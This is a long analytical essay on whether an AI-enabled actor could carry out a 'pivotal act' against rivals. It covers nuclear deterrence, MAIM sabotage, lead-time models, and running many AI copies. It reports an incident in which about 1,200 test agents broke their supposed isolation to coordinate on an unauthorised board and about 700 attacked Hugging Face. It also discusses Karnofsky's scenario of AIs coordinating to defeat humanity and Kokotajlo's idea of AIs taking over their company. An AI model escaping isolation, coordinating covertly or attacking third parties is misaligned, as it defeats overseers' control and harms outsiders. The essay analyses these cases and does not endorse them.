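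Some countries have arranged for retaliation to go ahead even if their leaders are dead. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to trigger retaliation automatically. These arrangements make it harder to deter retaliation with threats, because there may be nobody left to threaten. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) sets out the case for automating retaliation and the case against it, which is that handing nuclear decisions to machines is itself highly dangerous. An actor that frightened its rivals into automating their nuclear forces could cause the war it was trying to avoid.

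### How quickly the target can adapt

Much of the disagreement about deterrence concerns how fast AI gives the leader new military power and how fast its rivals adjust. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of the first American Columbia-class submarine. Its construction formally began in 2020 and should finish in 2031, and the class is due to serve until late in the century. If AI found a weakness in such a submarine, its owner might be unable to fix it quickly. Countermeasures such as netting and decoys take much less time to deploy.

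The leader would also have to build any new hardware it needed. A swarm of underwater drones or a shield of orbiting interceptors would take years, and other states could watch the work. But an AI that gets more out of existing satellite images and intercepted messages could arrive almost overnight, with no outward sign. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably hold, but they say a very fast takeoff, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within weeks or months, could create dangerous periods before rivals responded.

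Edward Geist, a researcher at the think tank RAND, is more sceptical. According to Winter-Levy, Geist argues that some of the search problems may be too hard for even extremely advanced AI to compute, though Winter-Levy wouldn't go that far himself. Geist also expects AI to help the side that is hiding, by making military deception more effective. Oscar Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, includes the argument that even an early superintelligence would probably fail to disable every weapon, and might leave dozens of warheads for retaliation. Pimpale thinks deterrence could fail by the mid-2030s.

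The sceptics have the better case if the leader is only months ahead, because even Pimpale's plan needs years of construction. Their case is weaker if AI can do decades of weapons research in a year or two. Their argument would then depend on physical limits, some of which a new kind of sensor might get around.

Someone would still have to decide to attack. Lalwani asks whether an American president would believe an AI system that claimed to know with certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. Nobody could test the claim except by launching the strike. American restraint in the late 1940s suggests that leaders may not use even a large advantage. An AI company acting alone would also have no nuclear forces to command.

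Rivals may react long before a disarming strike becomes possible. Experts on nuclear weapons and AI at RAND workshops in 2017 concluded that even a modest improvement in targeting could lead a country to rethink the size of its arsenal or the merits of striking first (Government Executive, 2018). *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that the mere impression of such an ability might undermine deterrence. An actor would then face more warheads, on higher alert, than when it started preparing.

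### Attacks below the nuclear threshold

An actor could avoid most of these difficulties if it stopped rival projects without provoking a nuclear reply. This may be possible, since several recent attacks on nuclear-armed states did not lead to a nuclear response. Kritik Bakış's *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* points out that Ukraine has hit targets deep inside Russia, some of them connected with Russia's nuclear forces. Iran has fired missiles at Israeli cities, and India and Pakistan attacked far across each other's borders in May 2025.

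They also didn't threaten to end the target's status as a great power permanently, whereas a pivotal act might. Nuclear-armed states resist pressure most when their territory or regime is at stake, even against a much richer opponent. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, but the United States has limited power over Russia on matters Russia cares about deeply. A government that believes its future security depends on AI may see the permanent loss of its AI programme as a matter of survival.

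Deniable sabotage lowers the risk of retaliation because the victim doesn't know whom to punish. Wildeford and Delaney expect AI to make sabotage easier to deny by imitating another country's code and methods. But sabotage becomes less deniable as it becomes more complete. If every leading AI project except one lost its models in the same week, the owner of the remaining project would be the obvious suspect.

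Smaller acts are easier to deny, but they may only slow rivals down. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), by David Abecassis, describes two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects. This slows both sides, but Abecassis had not yet seen cyberattacks, or even missile strikes, halt AI development in one of these games. He calls this a limited sample, and a game can only reflect what its designers and players think sabotage would achieve.

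### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. The paper proposes a theory of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state that sees a rival trying to dominate the world with superintelligence would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because every state knows this, none should try.

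MAIM threatens to make the attempt fail, whereas mutually assured destruction, which its name recalls, threatens an attacker with punishment afterwards. States would escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical strikes on data centres and, if necessary, broader hostilities. The proposal also includes talks on what each side will tolerate, and inspections to reduce guesswork.

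Such a threat works only if a state knows what will trigger it. The main example of a proposed trigger is a large fleet of AIs doing AI research without human help. Abecassis objects that this comes too late, because such a fleet might reach superintelligence before anyone could respond. A state could also get there in small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that most projections have the process taking months or years, and that vague threats can deter. Their example is the American threat of nuclear retaliation for a severe cyberattack, which doesn't specify how severe the attack must be. No cyberattack has brought down the American power grid. The comparison is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a power failure, while the automation of research can advance a little every week.

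A state also needs to see what its rivals are doing. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests using the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state that can't yet see whether its rival has crossed the line can't credibly threaten to punish it for crossing. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services spy on AI projects anyway and that security at most laboratories is very lax. Spies may well find out what a company is building, but they will have more trouble judging how capable the finished system will be, since its own developers often can't predict that.

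Wildeford and Delaney's objection about scattered or underground computing has grown stronger since they made it. Hendrycks and Khoja replied in September 2025 that leading projects needed billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide underground easily, and that protecting them would take time and slow the developer down. Their reply still holds for the biggest sites, but it will apply less to a project that later copies an existing capability with a fraction of the chips.

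Another objection, made by Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025), is that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. If success would be worth 100 to a state and sabotage would stop it 80% of the time, trying is worth 20 on average and giving up is worth nothing. The state should therefore try unless the attempt costs more than 20. To deter it, rivals would have to threaten something worse than the loss of the project. Abecassis expects this to push them towards attacks on other targets, which are more likely to start a war.

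Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might go ahead, but argue that MAIM would still help. The state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose slower, less threatening methods. If it ignored every warning, others would know its intentions. They also say critics blame MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. That is a fair reply to people who think there would be no sabotage without the theory, but it doesn't remove the risk of escalation, because the target of a cyberattack may not believe that the attacker intends to stop there.

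Delaney estimates probabilities for each step of the argument, assuming that the United States leads in AI and China sabotages its programme. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that China attacks and the United States backs down. The estimates are his own judgement, and a six-month delay would fall well short of a pivotal act unless the two countries used it to reach a lasting agreement.

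### Attack before the margin exists

MAIM implies that a project meant to shut down all other AI projects looks to its rivals like a bid for dominance, whatever its owner's motives. They have the strongest reason to attack while the project is unfinished, because it does not yet have the capability margin that would protect it. Pimpale makes the same point from the weaker side's position, arguing that sabotage works only if it comes before the leader has trained AIs smart enough to keep the lead. The rivals would therefore have to act when they knew least about whether the danger was real.

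The risk adds up over time. If a visible project faces a 5% chance of a serious attack each month, the chance of at least one is 26% over six months and 71% over two years. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war rather than sabotage if it lost hope of disrupting the leaders or stealing their models. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. Delaney notes that once such a war had begun, attacks on American AI infrastructure would seem less outlandish.

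A rival might hold back for several reasons. China could expect to catch up by copying or stealing the leader's methods, and many influential people there doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. Governments can also picture nuclear war more easily than life under another country's superintelligence. This restraint helps the actor only while its rivals underestimate it, which could change after a very impressive demonstration of its AI.

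The actor could try to reassure other states by promising not to use its AI to overthrow their governments, but Delaney doubts that any promise made beforehand could bind a country that later became too strong for anyone to enforce it. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends mutual restraint and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) calls for the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces. A state confident that it can survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack first, but it is also harder to stop with a pivotal act.

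An actor might keep a software breakthrough secret for months, such as a better way to analyse satellite images. But it couldn't hide thousands of new satellites or interceptors, and it would have to keep launching them for years while the submarines they were meant to defeat were still at sea.

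## How long a lead over rivals is needed

The satellites and interceptors for disarming a nuclear power take years to build, whereas AI developers are usually only months ahead of one another. But a short lead matters more when technology changes quickly, as Kokotajlo argued in the 2019 essay that AI Impacts republished. To support their view, sceptics of Bostrom's scenario often cited the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who forecast that the future will be "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". Kokotajlo accepted this forecast and still saw a chance of at least 30% that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

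### Thirty years of industrial progress

Kokotajlo measures military strength with the Elo rating from chess. A player rated *d* points above an opponent can expect to score 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>) per game, which is about 91% for a gap of 400 points. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state was at least 400 points above the entire world of 30 years earlier, and so could have conquered it. For example, he compares the Germany of 1939 with the world of about 1910. Some weapons became obsolete even faster. Iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete a decade or so later.

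Thirty years of progress at the old rate would take three years if progress ran 10 times as fast, and a little under four months if it ran 100 times as fast.

Critics replied that a project would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined to get so far ahead. Kokotajlo answered that it only needs more secrets than any single rival, because everyone can use what is public. Suppose there are 1,000 public discoveries, the leader has 50 secret ones, and each of 20 rivals has 40. The leader can use 1,050 discoveries and each rival 1,040, even though the rivals' secrets add up to 800. The rivals could overtake the leader by pooling their secrets, but Kokotajlo thought this would be difficult because AI research depends heavily on a few gifted people talking face to face.

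The historical step in the argument is weaker than it looks. Germany had small fuel reserves in 1939, and the Europe of 1910 might not have produced enough fuel to keep German tanks moving. In 2001 the United States invaded Afghanistan, where many of the major weapons dated from a war that had ended in 1989. It won quickly but lost the country 20 years later. Nuclear weapons also make old technology more useful to the weaker side. North Korea first tested a nuclear bomb 61 years after the United States did, and even a few bombs make an invasion very risky.

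### Time leads and idea leads

Kokotajlo found the main flaw himself, explaining in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time.

Suppose everyone gains 10 ideas a year and the leader is 30 ideas ahead of its rival. The rival needs three years to reach the leader's present level. If progress speeds up tenfold, everyone gains 100 ideas a year, and the same 30 ideas amount to a lead of only 0.3 years. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a surplus of 300 ideas, which is 30 years' worth of discoveries at the old pace. To build this surplus in three years, it would have to gain 190 ideas a year while its rival gained 100.

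Whether the time lead shrinks depends on how much progress is shared. In Kokotajlo's toy model, a project makes discoveries at a rate proportional to the number of ideas it can use. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, a project's ideas grow exponentially, as *e*<sup>*gt*</sup>, where *g* is the growth rate. A leader that is *τ* years ahead has *e*<sup>*g*(*t* + *τ*)</sup>. The leader's advantage in ideas keeps growing, but the rival always reaches the leader's present level after *τ* years. Kokotajlo compares the projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows, but the second car still passes every point three seconds after the first.

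He then supposes that 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research. For example, after the tenfold acceleration, both projects might gain 90 public ideas a year, while the leader adds 10 secret ones and the rival 9. After three years, the leader's surplus would have grown from 30 ideas to 33, but its time lead would have fallen from three years to four months.

| Pace of progress | Time lead needed | Time lead held if everyone hoards everything | Time lead held if all new ideas are public |
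|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial era | 30 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 10 times faster | 3 years | 3 years | 0.3 years |
| 100 times faster | 0.3 years | 3 years | 11 days |

If ideas are public, the leader always has a tenth of the lead it needs, because acceleration shrinks the existing lead and the required lead by the same factor. But if the leader keeps all its ideas secret, the same initial lead becomes sufficient at 10 times the industrial pace.

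### What survives the correction

Kokotajlo still believes that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage in a sufficiently fast transition, and that technology projects often have such leads, but he no longer expects these leads to last by default. In the discussion under his review, he describes a "strong automatic force" against such an advantage when many projects share in the progress. But progress could also be concentrated, and if a single company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a transition lasting several years, he thinks that would probably be enough.

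Christiano disagreed with Kokotajlo less than expected. He thought a major world power could plausibly pull ahead and eventually "win a war handily", and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. He did not expect the same of smaller entities such as companies. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones. He imagined a company taking over the American government through AI-assisted lobbying and activism, usually after its own AIs had taken over the company.

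Under Christiano's distinction, states have another advantage in carrying out a pivotal act, because a state can order its companies to share secrets with one another and keep them from everyone else. This brings the whole country closer to the case in the hoarding column of the table.

One commenter distinguished a broad advantage, across many capabilities, from a "tall" one, an overwhelming lead in a single important capability. The first discoveries in a neglected field tend to be the easiest, so whoever enters it first may pull far ahead before others notice. A pivotal act that depends mainly on hacking might need only a tall advantage. But so far, the leading developers seem to enter the same fields at nearly the same time, as Anthropic and OpenAI did when each found weaknesses in widely used cryptography.

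### Measured leads in late 2026

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored 174. The previous record was 169, held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Epoch AI finds that the record has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so the five-point gap corresponds to a little over four months of progress.

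This lead lasted eight days in public. By 17 November, OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with Fable 5.2, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Training and testing such a model takes longer than eight days, so OpenAI must have been well into that work when Anthropic released Fable.

Kokotajlo's standard is a lead of 30 industrial years. A four-month lead would meet it if progress ran about 84 times as fast as in the industrial era. An eight-day lead would require progress about 1,400 times as fast.

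Other tests rank the two models differently. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts Fable 5.2 first, whereas *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, cybersecurity and finance. Which company leads also depends on the field. With the previous pair of models, OpenAI held the record in mathematics but was three points behind Anthropic in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*). Google is close too, since its Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, level with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026).

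Open-weight models show how soon a capability becomes available to everyone. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the best open model's score. On 3 December the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November. The gap grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so an actor that measured it just before a release would overestimate how long its lead would last.

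The measured lead also depends on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones, possibly because developers tune their models to public tests. If so, the public results understate how far behind imitators are.

In cybersecurity, which matters more for a pivotal act than most subjects, the gap is somewhat longer than Raschka's figure for Kimi. Epoch AI's October estimate of six to seven months, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is based on GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had found its predecessor, GLM-5.2, to be four months behind on narrow tasks and seven on longer simulated attacks. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten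 months for earlier open models, so open models may be catching up. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) still judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

Converting points into months gives only a rough estimate. Epoch AI calculated in May 2026 that open-weight models had been an average of eight points and four months behind since January. At 14 points a year, eight points would be nearly seven months, not four. Records move in jumps, so a straight line through them can be months off.

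A more intuitive measure is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete with a 50% success rate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluation group METR to estimate that open models trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. Since the closed models' task length doubles every 5.5 months, they can handle tasks 2<sup>4.4/5.5</sup> = 1.74 times as long. That lead is useful in business, but it is much smaller than the lead Germany in 1939 would have had over the world of 1910.

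All these figures describe models that outsiders can test. Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In Kokotajlo's scenario the leading companies "go quiet" early, and an actor preparing a pivotal act would have an obvious reason to do the same. Its true lead could then be much longer than the published one, or it could be shorter or nonexistent if a rival is keeping a better model private.

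### What lengthens or shortens a lead

A simple extension of Kokotajlo's model shows how leaks affect a lead. Let *s* be the leader's extra secret discoveries each year, beyond those its rival makes in secret, as a share of the rival's total progress. Let *T* be how long a secret lasts before the rival has it too. Once the pace has been steady for a while,

time lead ≈ *s* × *T*

The pace of progress doesn't affect how long the lead is. If *s* is 20% and secrets last three years, the leader stays about seven months ahead, whether progress runs at the industrial pace or 100 times faster. If secrets last six months, the lead is about five weeks. Faster progress makes each week of lead more valuable, so a leader benefits from acceleration as long as its secrets don't also leak faster.

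Kokotajlo argued that they wouldn't, or not by nearly as much, because companies and governments would still consist of people using much the same internet. Britain failed to keep its early industrial technology at home because spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise, but a whole economy is much leakier than one AI project. He also pointed out that the Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project, the wartime American bomb programme, and still needed four more years to make its first bomb.

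The Soviet example may be too reassuring. Much of the delay came from the need to build reactors and plants for bomb material, whereas someone who steals a trained model can run it the same day on chips already in place. The thief also gets the combined result of many secret discoveries, even without learning what they were. A developer could therefore lose its lead through one stolen file even if it kept all its research notes secret.

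Rivals can imitate a model without stealing it. Anyone who can use the model can collect its answers to many questions and train another model on them, which is called distillation. The copy gains some of the original's abilities without revealing how the developer achieved them, and it tends to be somewhat less capable than the original. Distillation works only on models that outsiders can use, so a developer can prevent it by keeping its best model private.

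Keeping a model private to stop imitators means giving up sales. Kokotajlo thought an AI project could go without them for about five years, since DeepMind was then losing something like a billion dollars a year at its parent company's expense. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may be able to pull ahead of open ones by training directly on feedback from their users. A project with a private model has no outside users to learn from, so secrecy may also slow the leader down.

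Secrecy does not protect against a rival that makes the same discovery independently, as the nearly simultaneous proofs of VP ≠ VNP showed. When several companies have similar models and work on similar problems, *T* may be short even if nobody leaks anything.

Automated research could make the leader's own discoveries matter more. Suppose the leader's AI makes its research 10 times as fast, and a rival builds an equally good AI two months later. By then the leader has made progress that would have taken 20 months at the old pace. But the rival can now do the same, so it reaches that point two months after the leader did. The gap in ability has become much wider, but the time lead is still two months. To lengthen its time lead, the leader would have to slow the rival down or use an approach the rival can't reproduce. Fable 5.2 scored above the earlier trend, which might be an early sign that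 AI is speeding up AI research, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is "just one data point".

Acceleration therefore helps some acts much more than others. An actor that can attack with software on existing computers may be able to use 20 months' worth of extra progress within its two-month lead. If the act needs new machines, a 15-week wait for parts would outlast that lead.

### Scores and power over rivals

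A gap in Elo points predicts who will win because the rating comes from contests between the players, but a gap on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* doesn't. The index uses an arbitrary scale, and a highly specialised model can score low on it despite being very strong in its own field. Epoch AI gives GPT-6 Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1. That means it is almost certain which model is better, though the gap between them could still be small. It doesn't mean that Astra would have a 99% chance of being able to shut down Anthropic.

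The scores don't show that a model can do even ordinary work reliably. Hong gave Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none of the models met the organisation's standard for employees. An act against every rival would consist largely of unfamiliar tasks, and nobody could rehearse it in full.

A model that scores well below the record can also be dangerous. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six recent versions of Firefox, for about $1,000 each and without human help. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome. A better model might, in which case a few points would determine whether an attacker gets in. Those points would add little against Firefox, because the weaker model already gets in. The score doesn't show which case an actor will face, or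 whether a rival six months behind could retaliate.

An actor may not even know whether it is ahead. On 8 November 2026, OpenAI had the highest published score, but Anthropic already had a better model and released it the next day.

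## Many fast human-level copies in place of superhuman intelligence

An actor whose AI is no more intelligent than its rivals' could still run more copies of it, or run them faster. If enough fast, human-level copies can carry out a pivotal act, nobody has to build an AI that outthinks every human expert. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom treats speed, numbers and quality as separate ways of surpassing people, each suited to different work.

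A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster. *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a set of notes on Bostrom's book, quotes his example of a human brain running as software. At 10,000 times normal speed it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and at a million times it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, as a company or an academic field does on a modest scale. *Quality superintelligence* defines a quality superintelligence as a system at least as fast as a typical human mind "but qualitatively much more intelligent". The usual comparison is between people and other animals. For example, a chimpanzee would presumably not learn algebra even if it had a thousand years to try.

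Speed is more versatile than numbers, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book. Someone who thinks ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet about ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching at once would find it only a little sooner than one. Extra people help only with work that can be divided, and they must spend time sharing what they find. A group's one possible advantage is that its members may know different things and approach a problem differently.

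Bostrom thinks each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, so a large group of fast researchers might design a better mind. An actor only months ahead would need them to finish before its rivals caught up.

### Fifty uploaded researchers

In Arbital's example of a pivotal act through speed, an AI scans the brains of fifty researchers and runs them as software at 10,000 times normal speed. In one calendar year, each of them lives through 10,000 years, and together they do 500,000 researcher-years of work. Half a million ordinary researchers would do as much work in that year, but they could not speed up steps that must be done one after another. If a problem had 200 steps that each took an ordinary researcher a month and needed the result of the step before, the uploaded researchers could solve it in about 15 hours, while ordinary researchers would need almost 17 years,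 however many of them there were.

Yudkowsky thinks "decades or centuries of unrushed serial research" on alignment, much less than 10,000 years, could plausibly make the difference between a very good future and a worthless one. At 10,000 times normal speed, a century of research takes less than four days, so a one-week lead over rivals would allow about 190 years of work. At 100 times normal speed, a six-month lead would allow 50 years.

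To the researchers, an hour's wait for a reply would feel like more than a year, and a day-long computer experiment would feel like 27 years. They could do mathematics and check each other's arguments at full speed, but if alignment turns out to depend on training large models and seeing how they behave, they would spend most of their 10,000 years waiting for results.

The example also needs a very capable AI at the start. Arbital's AI can build molecular machinery and work out how to scan a brain accurately without simulating whole brains as test cases. This takes engineering far beyond what people can do, so the actor still needs a superhuman engineer, even though the uploads remove the need for a superhuman researcher. An AI company whose ordinary models had reached human level could skip the scanning, because it could already copy those models and speed them up.

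### Hundreds of millions of workers

Holden Karnofsky argued in his 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that such a company's models could defeat humanity by numbers alone. The essay is about AIs that turn against people, and it assumes that they are no smarter than people and can do anything a person working remotely can do.

Training a model takes far more computing than running it, and the argument relies on this difference. Karnofsky supposes that the first human-level AI takes 10<sup>30</sup> operations to train and 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second to run. The same amount of computing used in training could run one copy for 10<sup>30</sup> / 10<sup>14</sup> = 10<sup>16</sup> seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, which is more than 100 times the number of people in the American armed forces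 and their reserves. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on each computer. Karnofsky expects this could soon bring their number into the billions.

Training has since turned out to need less computing than Karnofsky assumed, which makes the starting population of copies smaller. Most of the Claude models of 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train. That much computing would run about 32,000 copies for a year if each copy needs as much as he assumed, or 320,000 if each needs only a tenth as much.

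A developer can also run copies on chips it didn't need for training, but this has limits too. The world had roughly 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If each did 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, and each copy needed the 10<sup>14</sup> that Karnofsky assumes, all of them together could run 80 million copies. No single actor owns more than a fraction of these chips. If a copy that thinks 100 times as fast needs 100 times as much computing, the world's chips could run only 800,000 copies at that speed.

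In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei is more optimistic about the hardware. He expects that by about 2027 the computers used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies of it at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. By Karnofsky's estimate of the compute each copy needs, one million copies at 10 times human speed would require 2.5 million H100s. That number could be much lower if each copy needed less compute, so estimates of how many copies an actor could run differ by factors of ten or more.

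A critic in *Analysing a 2036 takeover scenario* doubts that people would know how to manage hundreds of millions of new workers who arrived within a year, or that most industries could use them. The critic still finds Karnofsky's conclusion plausible and doesn't think it depends on such large numbers. *Superintelligence 6* mentions a broader doubt from the economist Robin Hanson, who finds it implausible that a single project could quickly match the capacity of the whole world.

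Rivals' copies are a bigger problem for a pivotal act than for Karnofsky's scenario. Karnofsky considers the objection that many companies and governments will have AI and will balance one another. He replies that this doesn't help if the AIs share goals that humans don't and coordinate against humans. An actor trying to stop its rivals can't count on such coordination, because it would presumably face AIs working for the rivals. If the actor runs three million copies and ten rivals run a million each, it has three times as many as any one rival but less than a third of their combined total. A commenter on *The Problem*, an essay on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that if human-level AIs exist for several years before much better ones, the better ones will arrive in a world that already has human-level AIs. By then, rivals would have had years to use their own copies for defence.

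### Amdahl's law

Even many extra copies can't speed up the parts of a project that consist of waiting. The technology writer Kevin Kelly has made this objection to the idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. He argues that even with faster thinking, slower processes would soon hold up progress.

Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s for computers with many processors, shows how severe this limit is. If a share *w* of a project's original duration is waiting, and everything else becomes *s* times as fast, then

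overall speed-up = 1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*) / *s*)

If 30% of a project's time is physical waiting and the rest runs 100 times faster, the whole project runs 1 / (0.3 + 0.007) = 3.3 times faster. Running the rest 10,000 times faster would barely increase that speedup.

| Share of the project that is waiting | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 99 times |
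| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |
| 99% | 1.01 times | 1.01 times | 1.01 times |

The last row corresponds to the engineer's estimate for hardware projects, on the pessimistic assumption that all the work after the design is waiting.

Adding copies also can't shorten thinking that must happen in order, whereas running faster can. Suppose a 100-week project consists of 30 weeks of waiting, 40 weeks of thinking that must happen in order, and 30 weeks of work that can be divided up. A million copies at normal speed would cut it to about 70 weeks. One team at 100 times normal speed would cut it to about 31 weeks, and adding a million copies at that speed would save only about two more days.

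Having many copies can reduce the waiting if the actor has the resources to test many designs at once. Instead of building one prototype, waiting 15 weeks and trying again, it could build 50 different ones and keep the best. But all 50 designs would be based on what the designers knew at the start. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark of research judgement, similarly notes that, in computer experiments, a longer run allows more rounds of learning, while a bigger cluster only allows more experiments in each round.

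AI research shows that one part of a job can become much faster without speeding up the whole job much. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, although AI had begun to automate some components. AI was then writing most of the production code at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026). If writing code took up 20% of the time in a research project and AI made it instantaneous, the whole project would be only 1.25 times as fast, by Amdahl's law.

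The laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, was more positive a few weeks later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build its successors, a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). AI now helps design models, tune their settings, generate training data and fix errors, according to Faisal's *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (2026). Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

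Kavukcuoglu did not claim that the process runs without people. His remarks and the report could both be right, because AI can contribute a lot to a model without making the whole research process much faster. The effect may also have grown since the report. Four releases in five weeks are weak evidence of faster research, since a company can release several versions of similar work. The formal assessment is better evidence than an interview with an executive who is also promoting a product, but it describes the situation in October.

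### Coordination and shared mistakes

Large groups of people are slow because their members have to keep each other informed. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of the American retailer Target. An employee can react to someone stealing chewing gum as quickly as anyone, but the procedures that put the employee there may have taken the company months or years to develop. Copies of one AI should spend less time keeping each other informed. They start with the same knowledge, and Bostrom expects that some digital minds could share memories directly.

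An OpenAI test of hacking skill in July 2026 showed that AI agents can already organise themselves on a fairly large scale. Each agent worked in a separate, supposedly isolated environment, but about 1,200 of them communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) investigated the incident at OpenAI's offices for METR and reported on it in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours of the first message, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings.

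The agents needed no human manager, and they kept up joint projects for several days. But there were only 1,200 of them, compared with Karnofsky's 300 million, and we can't tell from the incident how much more they achieved than a few agents with the same computing power would have. Much of their work also rested on a mistaken belief about how the test was scored. Communication among the agents didn't correct the mistake and may have helped spread it.

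Copies of one model are especially prone to shared mistakes, because they have the same training. If the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, the average judgement of *n* copies is only as reliable as that of

*n*<sub>effective</sub> = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent judges. With a correlation of just 0.1, a million copies are worth about ten independent judges, and a billion are worth no more. Kokotajlo arrived at the same number by another route in an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez. If one to five companies each run a million copies of one to three models, he said, there are basically ten minds making almost all the decisions. He was worried about whose values those minds would have, but the point applies to their blind spots too.

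Running many copies helps much more when only one needs to succeed and anyone can recognise the success. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of solving a problem, 300 copies have a 95% chance of solving it at least once. No number of copies will solve it if the model has a blind spot that makes the chance zero.

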